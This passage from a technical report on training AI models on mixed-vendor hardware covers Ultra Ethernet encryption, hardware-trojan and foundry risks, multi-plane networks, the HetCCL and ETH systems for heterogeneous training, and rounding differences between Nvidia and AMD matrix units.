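But the switch can still read addresses and measure packet sizes and timing, and the specification leaves attacks based on these patterns out of scope. Someone could use them to estimate how many accelerators a job uses and how long each training step takes. The switch can also drop or delay packets, and it can change the congestion marks, because switches have to write those marks and the tag does not cover them. Trimmed packets have lost their tag, so the receiving NIC may use them only for congestion control and retransmission, never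 to open a connection or place data.

An operator that turns encryption off can add an end-to-end checksum instead. The checksum catches accidental errors, but an altered switch could change the data and then recalculate the checksum, as it could with UALink's.

### The NIC that holds the keys

With end-to-end encryption, the cluster's operator has to trust the NICs instead of the switches. The specification requires part of each NIC to be trusted and offers no defence against an attacker inside that part. A hardware trojan inserted there at the foundry would have access to the data before encryption and after decryption.

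A compromised NIC that holds the shared domain key can derive the other members' sending keys, which makes it more dangerous than its position in the network suggests. If a compromised switch passed it copies of their packets, the NIC could decrypt them and also forge packets in another member's name. The consortium acknowledges that processes in the same domain have no security-level isolation from each other. An alternative mode for servers and their clients gives each client a key that cannot decrypt the other clients' traffic, but training needs many accelerators to exchange data with many others.

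An operator that distrusts its NICs could have the accelerators encrypt data before passing it to them. RDMA would still work, because a NIC can move data without decrypting it. Encryption would take accelerator time away from training, however, and the NIC could still stop the traffic.

### Compliant products and published tests

AMD's Pollara 400 was the first Ultra Ethernet NIC to reach many buyers. TechRadar's *AMD debuts a 400GbE AI network card* reported that it was shipping and that AMD planned an 800-gigabit successor, Vulcano, for 2026. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium describes Broadcom's 800-gigabit Thor Ultra as fully compliant. The Thor Ultra announcement lists encryption with Google's PSP protocol but does not mention Ultra Ethernet's own encryption layer. That layer is optional for compliance, so a buyer who wants it should ask for it by name.

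Ultra Ethernet only requires switches to spread traffic by hashing and to mark packets as they leave a congested queue, which most data-centre Ethernet switches already do. Packet trimming and two link-level features are optional. Arista planned to add features from version 1.0 of the specification to its 7060X and 7800R switches, according to GIXtools' *Ultra Ethernet Consortium publishes 1.0 specification, readies Ethernet for HPC, AI*, apparently a repost of a trade article.

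The two most relevant published tests cover only parts of a mixed network. In Signal Integrity Journal (2026), the test-equipment maker Keysight announced what it described as the first public demonstration of Ultra Ethernet interoperability. Keysight and Broadcom ran the two link-level features at 800 gigabits per second. One resends damaged packets on a single cable, and the other stops a sender from overfilling the buffer at the far end. Broadcom supplied the switch chip and Keysight the test platform, according to Converge Digest. The demonstration did not cover spraying, connection setup or encryption between two vendors' NICs.

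Nokia's *AMD Pensando Pollara Validation* (2026) covers a setup closer to what an operator would buy. Nokia had already tested a cluster design with AMD MI300X accelerators, Nokia switches and Broadcom's Thor 2 NICs, and then validated the design with AMD's NICs. This is good evidence that an operator can change NIC vendor and keep its switches, but weaker evidence that the two vendors' NICs can be mixed in one job.

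Mixing NICs from different vendors requires the vendors to agree on many details. For example, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) record a correction to the published steps for constructing an encryption key, which had not matched the consortium's reference implementation. If one vendor had followed the text and another the implementation, their NICs could have derived different keys and rejected each other's packets. Vendors may also invent their own methods of choosing paths, and Hoefler and colleagues warn that different methods in one network can interfere.

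More systematic tests are being developed. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium announced compliance and interoperability programmes when it released version 1.0 of its specification (Meanor, 2025, *UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale*). *AI Fabric Bench* (2026), a July draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, sets out vendor-independent performance tests for RoCE and Ultra Ethernet networks.

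The largest cloud companies may not wait for Ultra Ethernet, since StorageReview suggests that some of them care more about controlling their own hardware than about compliance. Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI have a separate protocol called MRC, which Lockwood compares with the consortium's in *Ultra Ethernet*. An operator could therefore buy NICs from two vendors and find that RoCE is the only protocol they share, even though both NICs spread packets over many paths.

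### Which mix is worth buying

With end-to-end encryption, a compromised switch can stop or slow traffic but cannot leak or corrupt the data, so an operator can add switch vendors without giving more companies access to the model. If the operator keeps each vendor's switches on separate routes, an attacker would need to compromise every vendor's switches to stop the whole network. This makes switches the best place in the network to mix suppliers.

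If all the NICs share a secure domain, one compromised foundry is enough to leak the traffic. At an illustrative 5% risk per foundry, splitting the NICs between two independent foundries raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 9.75% and cuts the chance that every NIC stops from 5% to 0.25%. An operator that mainly fears theft is therefore better off buying all its NICs from the supplier it trusts most, while one that mainly fears a stoppage is better off giving each vendor pool its own make of NIC.

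Separate NICs help more if each pool has its own secure domain, because a stolen key then decrypts only one pool's traffic. Data that crosses between pools needs another domain, which the operator can restrict to a few NICs. This separation would not protect the weights if each pool held a complete copy and sent it through its own NICs, for example when loading a checkpoint.

Using NICs made at a different foundry than the accelerators does little for secrecy within a pool. The accelerators hold the weights in readable form, and the NICs can read whatever passes through them, so the operator would be trusting two foundries instead of one. A different foundry might help if a trojan in the accelerators needs a cooperating NIC to get data out of the cluster.

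All these gains depend on the brands using different foundries, and Broadcom and Marvell probably use the same one. With InfiniBand or a complete Spectrum-X network, the buyer cannot choose who designs either part.

### Several networks side by side

An operator can keep each vendor's switches separate by building the network as several planes, each a complete set of switches with no links to the others. Each NIC has several ports and connects one to each plane. For example, an 800-gigabit NIC might have four 200-gigabit ports. Ultra Ethernet supports this directly. The ports share one address, each entropy value belongs to one port, and the NIC spreads a single transfer over all the planes.

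Even operators with no interest in security have a good reason to build planes, because planes let them connect more NICs without adding a third layer of switches. Broadcom (2026) lists its Tomahawk 6 switch chip at 102.4 terabits per second, enough for 128 ports of 800 gigabits or 512 ports of 200. A full-bandwidth network with two layers of k-port switches can connect k²/2 NICs, which is 8,192 with the faster ports and 131,072 with the slower ones. Connecting each NIC to four planes of 200-gigabit ports brings its total bandwidth back to 800 gigabits per second. An operator can use a different vendor's switches in each plane without changing this layout.

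If one of m equal planes stops, (m − 1)/m of the bandwidth remains, which is 50% with two planes and 75% with four. Transfers that had used the full bandwidth then take twice as long with two planes and 1.33 times as long with four. Training slows by less, because accelerators spend only part of each step waiting for the network. If that part is 20%, the step takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 times as long with two planes and about 1.07 times as long with four, so the cluster would train at 83% or 94% of normal speed.

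These figures assume that a trojan affects only one plane. If two vendors supply two planes each, a trojan in one vendor's chips can stop half the network, so four planes are no better than two. The 75% figure requires four vendors with four separate foundries, which are hard to find.

A plane that fails completely is also easier to handle than one that misbehaves. Packets sent through a failed plane get no acknowledgements, so a well-designed NIC stops using the entropy values that route packets to it. But the NIC applies a single limit on unacknowledged data across all its planes. A compromised plane that delayed and marked every packet could make the sender cut that limit, which would slow the healthy planes too.

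NICs can steer traffic around marked paths, but the specification suggests that they stop doing so when about 50% of paths are congested, because no better paths are left. One bad plane would reach that threshold in a two-plane network but not in a four-plane one. An operator with two planes could raise the threshold, or compare the planes' delays and switch off the worse one. The comparison is fairly easy because both planes carry a similar sample of the same traffic.

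Encryption can also let one plane affect the others. To limit attempts at forgery, version 1.0 requires a NIC to drop all packets in a secure domain once too many have failed the tag check. A compromised switch on one plane could corrupt enough packets to trigger this, and the NIC would then drop good packets from the other planes too. The operator sets the threshold and can clear the count by changing keys. Before relying on planes from different vendors, the operator should test this case by corrupting traffic on one of them.

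### Networks that operators have built

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs connected by eight InfiniBand planes. Each server had eight GPUs and eight NICs, one NIC per plane. If a plane stopped, the GPU beside that plane's NIC would have to send its data through a neighbouring GPU. DeepSeek chose this layout for cost and performance. The NICs and switches were also Nvidia's, so the cluster shows that planes work in training but does not test a mix of vendors.

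Meta came closer to mixing vendors in 2024, when it built two clusters of 24,576 Nvidia GPUs each to compare two kinds of network at scale. One used RoCE with switches from Arista and designs from the Open Compute Project, and the other used Nvidia's InfiniBand. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on the Ethernet cluster and smaller ones on the InfiniBand cluster. A trojan in one network's switches could have stopped that cluster and left the other running, but a job on the stopped cluster would have had to move to different GPUs to use the other network.

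Meta has since bought more kinds of Ethernet switch. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Meta would add Spectrum-X switches to its network and run them with Meta's own switch software, which already ran on switches with other companies' chips. Using the same software makes it easier to operate several vendors' switches, but a fault or malicious change in that software could affect all of them at once.

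## Running one training job on chips from several vendors

NICs and switches from different companies can share a network because they follow common standards. The software that runs on accelerators has no such standard. A mixed job is a single training run that uses accelerators from several vendors at once. To run one, an operator has to get the chips to exchange data, divide the work so that fast chips don't wait for slow ones, and adapt the model's code to each vendor. Researchers and companies have developed solutions to these problems, but none of the tests below measured protection against a trojan.

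### Why NCCL and RCCL cannot join one all-reduce

Training programs leave the exchange of data to a communication library, which is NCCL for Nvidia's GPUs and RCCL for AMD's. During a collective operation, the library determines which piece of data each accelerator sends next, where it goes in the receiver's memory, and how the receiver detects that it has arrived. Both libraries do this with small programs that run on the accelerators. Each library's programs run only on its own vendor's GPUs, so a job that used both vendors' GPUs would work only if the two libraries followed exactly the same rules.

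The communication rules differ between vendors, partly because engineers adapt them to each chip. Zhang and colleagues describe one such change in their report on training with AMD GPUs at Meta. RCCL, AMD's communication library, had a fast protocol for small messages that wrote 128 bytes at a time, but AMD's chips handle memory in lines of 64 bytes, which split each write in two. The engineers replaced it with a protocol that fits 56 bytes of data and an 8-byte arrival flag into one line. This doubled the speed of all-gather, an operation in which every accelerator receives all the others' data. An Nvidia GPU using 128-byte units would read the flag from the wrong place.

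Older libraries such as Gloo and OpenMPI can connect different vendors' chips because the servers' CPUs handle the data transfer. The sending server copies the data from its accelerator into its main memory, called host memory, and sends it to the receiving server's host memory. The receiving server then copies it into its own accelerator.

These extra copies are slow. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 2 GB transfers, copying out to host memory on one side and back in on the other took, on average, more than 3.8 times as long as making two copies within accelerator memory. Gloo also added a fixed delay of about 1.73 milliseconds to each transfer, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 milliseconds for the vendors' own libraries.

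### How HetCCL connects the vendors

HetCCL is a communication library for jobs that mix vendors' chips, written mainly at Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It relies on a standard RDMA interface, the one thing the different vendors' servers have in common. Vendors sell accelerators in complete servers, so the chips inside each server are all alike, and data passes between different vendors' chips only over the scale-out network.

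HetCCL groups the accelerators by vendor, and each group uses its vendor's library for communication within the group. The accelerators closest to a NIC handle the traffic with other groups, and HetCCL divides that traffic among them in proportion to the speed of their NICs.

For a transfer between groups, a program on the server's CPU directs the work, but the data never enters host memory. The data is split into pieces, 4 MB each by default, so that the accelerator can copy one while the NIC sends another. The sending accelerator copies each piece into a reserved buffer in its own memory. The NIC sends it from there to a similar buffer in the receiving accelerator's memory, and the receiving accelerator copies it to its final place. The program also puts a placeholder in the accelerator's work queue, which stops later calculations from starting before the data has arrived.

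Adding up gradients is harder than moving them, because the addition needs code that runs on the accelerators. Smaller vendors often provide no convenient way to write such code, but their communication libraries can add gradients. HetCCL arranges the data so that these libraries do all the adding.

Suppose vendor A has two chips whose gradients for one weight are 2 and 3, and vendor B has two with gradients of 4 and 6. A's library adds its pair and stores the result, 5, on A's first chip. B's library does the same and gets 10. HetCCL then sends the 10 to A's second chip. A's library treats it as that chip's own contribution, adds it to the 5, and gets 15, the total for all four chips. HetCCL sends the 15 back to B, and each vendor's library copies it to its other chip.

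A real gradient contains billions of numbers, so HetCCL has A's chips add up one half and B's chips add up the other. With two groups, each group sends and receives about as much data as a single copy of the gradient. The method needs at least two accelerators in every group. If a group has only one, the server's processor does the adding instead.

In this arrangement, a compromised pool can corrupt the result by reporting false gradients of its own or by changing the totals it calculates for the other vendor's chips. The random-weight check that accelerators can use on a switch's sums would also expose a changed total, but it would miss a false gradient because the compromised chip would use the same false numbers in the check.

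### Tests with four vendors

HetCCL supports chips from eight vendors, and Wang and colleagues tested it with chips from four. They name only Nvidia, whose A800 is a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Because the other three vendors are anonymous, readers can't tell whether the chips came from different foundries.

| Vendor | Servers | Accelerators per server | Network links per server |
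|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (A800) | 4 | 8 | 8 at 200 gigabits per second |
| Vendor 1 | 2 | 16 | 1 at 100 gigabits per second |
| Vendor 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 at 400 gigabits per second |
| Vendor 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 at 400 gigabits per second |

In tests with two servers from different vendors, HetCCL's all-gather reached 85.7 to 97.8% of the bandwidth that the slower vendor's library achieved between two of its own servers. All-reduce reached at most 70.8%, because HetCCL's method of summing values requires extra traffic within each group.

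A test on Nvidia hardware alone supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues split four servers with identical Nvidia chips into two groups and treated the groups as if they came from different vendors. All-gather ran at 97.4% of NCCL's bandwidth, but all-reduce ran at only 59.1%.

The effect of a slower all-reduce depends on how long the accelerators wait for it. Running all-reduce at 70.8% of normal speed makes each step about 4% longer if they normally spend 10% of the step waiting for it, and about 12% longer if they normally spend 30%.

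Wang and colleagues also trained two small language models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a mix of Nvidia and Vendor 1 servers. Each step took 9.1% less time for the smaller model and 16.9% less for the larger one with HetCCL than with Gloo, which copies data through host memory. These savings are much smaller than the difference in transfer speed because the accelerators spent most of each step calculating. Wang and colleagues expect a larger gain on bigger models and clusters, where communication takes up more of the step.

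A separate test measured training speed for an 8-billion-parameter model as the cluster grew. With one Nvidia server and one from another vendor, a step took 7.6% longer than on two Nvidia servers. Two servers from each vendor gave 56% more throughput than two Nvidia servers, and four from each raised throughput by up to another 51%. Each doubling of the hardware would ideally add 100%, but the batch stayed at 512 sequences, so each accelerator had less to calculate between data exchanges.

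The paper is inconsistent about which vendor's chips were used with Nvidia's in this test. The main text names both Vendor 3 and Vendor 1's chip, and an appendix table lists Vendor 3's. Vendor 3 is more likely, since the largest run needed four non-Nvidia servers and the researchers had only two from Vendor 1.

The 7.6% figure also comes from a favourable case. The four-server mix had 56% more throughput than the Nvidia pair and 64% more than the other vendor's pair, so the other vendor's servers were only about 5% slower than Nvidia's. Mixing chips with very different speeds requires an uneven division of the work.

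### Dividing the batch between fast and slow pools

With data parallelism, the pools split each batch, and none can start the next step until all have contributed their gradients. The slowest pool therefore determines the step time.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 sequences, pool A processes 3 a second and pool B processes 2. If each gets 500, A finishes in 167 seconds and B in 250, so the step takes 250 seconds and A is idle for a third of it. If A gets 600 and B gets 400, both finish in 200 seconds. In general, if pool i processes rᵢ sequences a second, its best share of a batch of B sequences is

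nᵢ = B × rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ),

and the calculation then takes B / (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) seconds, plus the time for communication.

The pools' gradients need different weights too. If ḡ_A and ḡ_B are the average gradients of the two pools, the correct average for the whole batch is

ḡ = 0.6 ḡ_A + 0.4 ḡ_B.

Giving the pools equal weight would make each sequence in B count 1.5 times as much as one in A. The model would still train, but on a distorted mix of the data.

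An uneven split depends on each pool keeping its expected speed. If a trojan halved B's speed to one sequence a second, its 400 sequences would take 400 seconds and the step would take twice as long. The operator could give A 750 sequences and B 250 to cut the step to 250 seconds. Without B, A would take 333 seconds to process the whole batch. A slow pool can therefore still be useful if the operator trusts its results.

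Real systems have to assign whole micro-batches, the small portions in which a pipeline processes its data. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure for this. The system assigns one micro-batch at a time, each to the pipeline where it would delay the overall finishing time least. That time includes summing gradients as well as calculation.

### Uneven pipeline stages

A training job can also divide the model rather than the batch, with each vendor's chips holding some of the layers. Wang and colleagues split a 36-layer model this way in their comparison with Gloo. Eight Nvidia GPUs held 26 layers, and 16 of Vendor 1's accelerators held the other 10.

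Only activations and their gradients have to pass between vendors' chips in such a pipeline, which requires much less communication than an all-reduce. *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure* (Kumar, Temura and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs. Pipeline parallelism needed eight exchanges per step, averaging 67 KB each, while data parallelism needed two, averaging 4.4 GB each. Tensor parallelism needed about 350, which makes it a poor choice between vendors even though each exchange is small.

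Memory limits how unevenly an operator can divide the layers. A chip that is three times as fast should hold three times as many layers, but it may not have room for them. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 has nearly three times the computing power of the A100 but, in the versions used there, only about 15% more memory. Software can save memory by discarding activations and recalculating them later, but this takes up some of the faster chip's time.

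Layers are also large units of work. Yu and colleagues describe a 40-layer model split into eight stages of five layers each. Moving one layer into or out of a stage changes that stage's work by 20%, so the split can rarely match the chips' speeds exactly. By contrast, moving one sequence in a batch of 1,024 to another pipeline shifts only about 0.1% of the total work. It also takes no extra memory, because a pipeline's memory use depends on the size of its micro-batches, not their number.

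Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of memory limits and coarse units on a mix of Huawei Ascend 910B2 and 910B3 chips. The 910B2 is about 1.2 times as fast as the 910B3 but has the same 64 GB of memory. HexiScale and Metis, two earlier systems that balance the work by moving layers, left the slowest device working 1.92 and 1.87 times as long as the fastest, respectively, on a 175-billion-parameter model. Without the memory limits, Metis's ratio would have stayed between 1.09 and 1.13 for every model tested, so most of the imbalance came from memory.

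If the model is divided so that neither vendor's accelerators hold all the layers, a trojan in one vendor's chips can read only part of the weights. With data parallelism, each pool holds all of them. But when the model is divided and one pool stops, the job loses that pool's layers. The operator then has to load a checkpoint onto the remaining chips, which may not have enough memory for the whole model. Either pool can also corrupt the training, because the activations pass through both.

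### Adding gradients that the pools store differently

Pools with different chips may also need different forms of parallelism. Suppose pool A keeps each weight matrix whole on one chip, while pool B has less memory per chip and splits each matrix across two. For matrices P and Q, a chip in pool A stores the gradients in the order P-left, P-right, Q-left, Q-right. In pool B, one chip has P-left and Q-left and the other has P-right and Q-right. An ordinary all-reduce sums the first number from every chip, then the second, and so on, so it would add gradients of different weights together.

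One solution is to pad B's lists with zeros until they match A's, but the chips then have to send the extra zeros. Another is to run a separate all-reduce for each matching piece, but so many small operations use the network inefficiently. ETH instead cuts A's gradients into the same pieces as B's, puts them in the same order, and combines the pieces that go to the same chips into larger blocks. In tests by Yu and colleagues, ETH was 1.38 to 1.71 times as fast as handling each piece separately and 1.56 to 2.74 times as fast as padding.

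### How ETH, HexiScale, Metis and Zorse compare

HexiScale and Metis search for a good way to combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism on different kinds of chips. Yu and colleagues say that both balance the work by giving stages different numbers of layers. Guo and colleagues say that both can also use uneven batches, although HexiScale users have to set them by hand. Kumar and colleagues also list both among the systems that divide data, tensors and layers unevenly. These descriptions may differ partly because HexiScale doesn't set the batch sizes itself.

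ETH runs several pipelines side by side, each with its own mix of chips, number of stages and share of the batch. It searches for the division with the shortest predicted step time, using measurements of every type of chip made before training. The search does not guarantee the best division, but for a 13-billion-parameter model it took about 200 seconds, whereas Metis needed more than two hours.

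Zorse applies data parallelism within groups of GPUs and pipeline parallelism between the groups. The groups can differ in size and contain several types of GPU. To save memory, Zorse splits each group's layers into smaller sets and keeps only the current set and the next one on the GPUs, with the rest in host memory. For example, if a group has 12 layers in six sets, its GPUs hold the weights of four layers at a time instead of 12.

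| System | Division of work | Hardware in the tests | Result | Mixed vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HetCCL | Uneven layers, or a shared batch | Up to 64 accelerators, Nvidia with another vendor | Step 7.6% longer than on Nvidia alone, with two servers | Yes |
| ETH | Uneven batches and layers | Up to 1,024 Ascend chips; separately, A100 with RTX 3090 | On Ascend, 1.36 to 2.00 times as fast as HexiScale and 1.20 to 1.84 times as fast as Metis | No, different models of one vendor |
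| HexiScale | Uneven layers; uneven batches set by hand | Tests by Yu and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues | Slower than ETH and Zorse | No, in these tests |
| Metis | Uneven layers; accounts differ on batches | Tests by Yu and colleagues | Slower than ETH | No, in these tests |
| Zorse | Uneven groups, layers and batches | Up to 128 Nvidia GPUs | About 1.4 to 4.0 times HexiScale's throughput | No, generations or models of one vendor |

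Each system's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and the table includes no direct test of ETH against Zorse. The advantage also depends on the job. With a batch of four sequences, much smaller than those in frontier runs, ETH was only 2 to 10% faster than the older systems because it had almost nothing to divide.

Chips from one vendor can share a communication library, so these systems avoid the main difficulty of a mixed job. An operator with Nvidia and AMD GPUs would have to combine a system like ETH with a library like HetCCL. Zorse is a partial exception because it already uses Gloo, which works across vendors, for some of the traffic between groups. Each group could in principle use a different vendor's chips, but Guo and colleagues tested only Nvidia GPUs.

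Yu and colleagues compared the full ETH system with a version that put each type of chip in its own pipelines, as an operator with separate vendor pools would do. On a mix of A100s and RTX 3090s, separating the chips didn't slow training for two of the five models, but it made steps 17% to 36% longer for the other three. The A100 has almost four times the computing power of the 3090, so the slowdown might differ for two vendors' current flagship chips, which are more alike.

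Uneven batches did not noticeably change what a 70-billion-parameter model learned when Yu and colleagues trained it for 2,000 steps on a mix of Ascend 910B2 and 910B3 chips. Its loss (the error that training reduces) stayed within about 0.1% of the other systems' loss. The test did not cover differences in how chips round numbers, which can also arise when the chips come from different vendors.

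### How large a mixed job can get

The largest mixed-vendor run that Wang and colleagues report used eight servers with 64 accelerators, half of them Nvidia's. According to Kumar and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 4 on about 32,000 GPUs, about 500 times as many. ETH's tests with 1,024 chips show that software can plan how to divide work unevenly at a larger scale, but all those chips were Huawei's.

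Larger mixed-vendor jobs than the documented 64-accelerator test may well exist, particularly in China, where a company may own older Nvidia GPUs and be unable to buy enough new ones. The test was too small to show how a mixed job behaves when machines fail every day. HetCCL has no failure handling beyond what the vendors' libraries provide, so a long run would need other software to detect when a pool has stopped and restart the job without that pool.

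### What it took to move Meta's training to AMD

Even with a library that connects the vendors, each pool needs a version of the model's code that runs well on its own chips. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Meta and AMD, describe in detail what that involves for AMD's MI350X. They compared the chip with Nvidia's B200 on ten of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on or watch. Each job ran on 8 to 128 GPUs from a single vendor, so the comparison doesn't show how the two chips would perform together.

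With the same number of GPUs and the same batch size, AMD's MI350X averaged 101.2% of the B200's throughput. Results ranged from 82% to 130%, and six of the ten models were slower on the MI350X. This near-equality may not hold outside Meta's data centres, because Meta runs the B200 at 750 watts to allow air cooling, while 1,000 watts is common elsewhere. Meta runs the MI350X at 1,000 watts.

Getting the code to run was the easier part. AMD provides tools that translate programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, into code for AMD's equivalent. Meta uses AI agents to fix what the tools get wrong. The agents compile the code, read the error messages and try again until it works. They can also write a substitute when AMD has no equivalent of an Nvidia library.

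Making the translated code fast took much more work, because developers had tuned it for Nvidia's GPUs for years. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's in groups of 64, so code written for the smaller groups can leave half of an AMD group idle. The MI350X also spreads its calculations over eight dies. When thousands of threads add to the same number in memory, the dies have to coordinate every addition, and such code could run more than ten times slower than on the B200.

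The engineers solved this by having each block of threads add up its own values first, then add the total to the shared number once. In one data-validation program, this reduced the shared additions from about a million to about a thousand per batch and made the program up to 4.3 times as fast. Meta then taught its AI agents to recognise the same problem elsewhere. The agents succeeded on more than 80% of the dozens of programs they tried and cut development time by about a factor of ten.

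The engineers also had to speed up communication. RCCL was at first only half as fast as NCCL, and they narrowed the gap to 10 to 15%. They changed the models to use the MI350X's larger memory, for example by processing bigger batches. On one model, all the changes together gave 1.5 times the throughput of the directly translated version.

Matrix multiplications still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200, partly because the MI350X has to emulate one of Nvidia's number formats with three multiplications. The model that ran at 82% of the B200's speed used that format heavily.

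Meta now uses tens of thousands of AMD MI350X GPUs for production training, and it has trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000. Models trained on one vendor's chips ended up with losses within 0.3% of those trained on the other's, so Meta could move these jobs between the two vendors' pools. Meta and AMD have released their improvements to the open-source software, so other operators would not have to repeat all of the work, but they would still have to tune any code specific to their own models.

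Running a second vendor's chips also brought new kinds of failure. The share of training jobs that failed on the MI350X has more than halved from its peak but is still higher than on Meta's Nvidia machines. The hardest problem was silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without crashing. To find faulty chips, Meta runs the same calculation on all the GPUs in a server and removes the server if one GPU's result differs from the rest. This works for a single defective chip, but all the GPUs in a server come from the same vendor. If a foundry had put the same trojan in each of them, they could all give the same wrong result, and the comparison would not detect it.

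## Numerical differences between vendors' chips

Meta can find a defective GPU by comparing its results with those of its neighbours, because identical chips running the same code should give identical results. Results from different vendors' chips often differ in the last digits even when all the chips work correctly. In a mixed job, these differences can make copies of the model diverge. An operator comparing vendors' results therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference it still accepts as ordinary rounding.

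### Why correct chips disagree

A chip stores each value in a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps 8 significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a chip adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right, its first sum is 257, halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule rounds a tie to the number whose last stored digit is 0, which here is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the chip adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, the right answer.

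Accelerators usually multiply bfloat16 numbers but keep the running total in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. A small number added to a large total can still be lost to rounding, but only when the total is much larger than it would need to be in bfloat16. In FP32, 16,777,216 is the first whole number to which adding 1 has no effect.

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. Software splits the sum into pieces to keep the whole chip busy, and the best split depends on the chip and the size of the matrices. Two vendors' libraries will therefore usually add the same products in different orders. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, fixes the result of a single addition but not the order of a long sum. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes documentation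 that leaves the order, the rounding and the handling of very small inputs unspecified for Nvidia's matrix units.

### How Nvidia's and AMD's matrix units add

Accelerators multiply matrices in matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. The unit computes a group of products and shifts them to line up their binary points with that of the largest number. It then cuts off digits beyond a fixed place, adds the group in one step and rounds the total. Vendors choose different group sizes, cut-off points and rounding rules.

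Because the vendors don't publish these details, researchers have to infer them from the chips' outputs. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) presents software models of 11 Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 to the B200. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) does the same for three generations of AMD GPUs. The table gives their findings for 16-bit inputs with FP32 totals.

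| Chip | Products added at once | Binary places kept when lining up | Final rounding | Very small FP16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 8 | 24 | Cuts off the extra digits | Kept |
| Nvidia H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | Cuts off the extra digits | Kept |
| AMD MI100 | 4 in FP16, 2 in bfloat16 | All | To nearest | Kept |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4, or 2 with some bfloat16 instructions, added in pairs | Rounds to FP32 after each addition | To nearest | Treated as zero |
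| AMD MI300A, MI300X | 8 | 24 | To nearest | Kept |

"Very small" here means below about 0.00006, the point at which FP16 starts to lose significant digits.

The B200 and the MI300X can give different answers to the same sum. Suppose the running total is 1 and the unit adds 16 products of 2⁻²⁶ each. The exact answer is 1 + 2⁻²², or about 1.00000024. The B200 lines up every product with the running total and keeps 25 binary places, so it drops every product and gets 1. The MI300X adds the products to each other before it adds the running total. The first eight products sum to 2⁻²³ and so do the second eight, and both sums are large enough to keep, so its answer is exact. In other cases the B200 is more accurate, because it keeps one more binary place when it lines products up. If the running total is 0 and the unit adds a product of 1 to seven products of 2⁻²⁵, the B200 gets 1 + 2⁻²³, while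 the MI300X drops the small products and gets 1.

Cutting off digits before a calculation also differs from rounding the exact answer towards zero. Suppose a unit keeps three decimal places and calculates 1 − 0.0004. Rounding the exact answer, 0.9996, towards zero gives 0.999, but cutting off the digits of 0.0004 before subtracting gives 1.000. Valpey and colleagues used an automated theorem prover to generate inputs that reveal the difference, and found that the three generations of Nvidia units they modelled cut off the digits first. Earlier researchers had described Nvidia's units as rounding towards zero.

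The chips differ more with FP8, a family of 8-bit formats. The H100's FP8 unit keeps only 13 binary places, compared with 25 on the B200 and 24 on the MI300X. The H100 therefore drops any product smaller than about 1/8,000 of the largest number in its group, while the other two chips still count it. An FP8 job that mixed two generations of Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and B200, could have larger numerical differences than one that mixed the B200 with the MI300X. Precision on the H100 also depends on the instruction used, because one instruction converts FP8 inputs to FP16 and uses the more precise 16-bit unit.

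Very large numbers can cause a worse disagreement. If the product of two bfloat16 numbers reaches 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), the MI300X replaces it with infinity, while Nvidia's units keep its value until the end of the addition. When two such products cancel, Nvidia's answer is 0 and the MI300X's is "not a number", an error value that spreads to every later result that uses it. Values in a normal training run are far smaller, so this would matter mainly in a run that was already failing.

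### How good the models are, and how large the errors

Khattak and Mikaitis began with inputs designed to reveal one feature at a time. They then ran random inputs through both the model and the real chip, and corrected the model until the outputs matched. The final Nvidia models matched the chips on every test, the largest of which used 100 million inputs. Earlier researchers' descriptions of the V100, simulated in the same way, gave wrong results for 45 to 55% of one set of random FP16 inputs.

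The model of the MI300X needed four rounds of correction. In one round, a single mismatch among 1.25 million FP16 inputs revealed a rounding step that the researchers had missed. The final model matched the chip on 10 million random inputs for each 16-bit format and on 20 million for FP8. From these results, Khattak and colleagues calculate that the chance of another random input exposing an error is less than about 1.4 in a million for the 16-bit formats. This figure applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and it would not rule out a trojan triggered by one particular input.

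The models don't cover every chip an operator might mix. Khattak and colleagues had no access to chips of the MI350X's generation, and neither study covers TPUs or Trainium.

Both studies measured how far the errors build up by simulating a method that uses low-precision units to imitate a high-precision multiplication. With 16-bit inputs, AMD's three generations had similar errors, while the B200's error was consistently larger and grew with the length of the sum. Khattak and colleagues attribute this to the B200's final rounding, which cuts off digits. This always moves a result towards zero, so the errors add up, whereas rounding to nearest moves some results up and others down, so much of the error cancels. When Khattak and Mikaitis changed the final rounding in their B200 model to nearest, its accuracy improved.

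Older chips are sometimes more accurate than newer ones. In two of the FP16 tests, which summed a million terms, the V100's error was about a hundredth of the B200's, although the V100 keeps fewer binary places. Khattak and Mikaitis suspect that the V100's errors offset each other by chance, and leave a full analysis to later work. These tests demand far more precision than training does, so they are better evidence of the direction of the errors than of their effect on a model.

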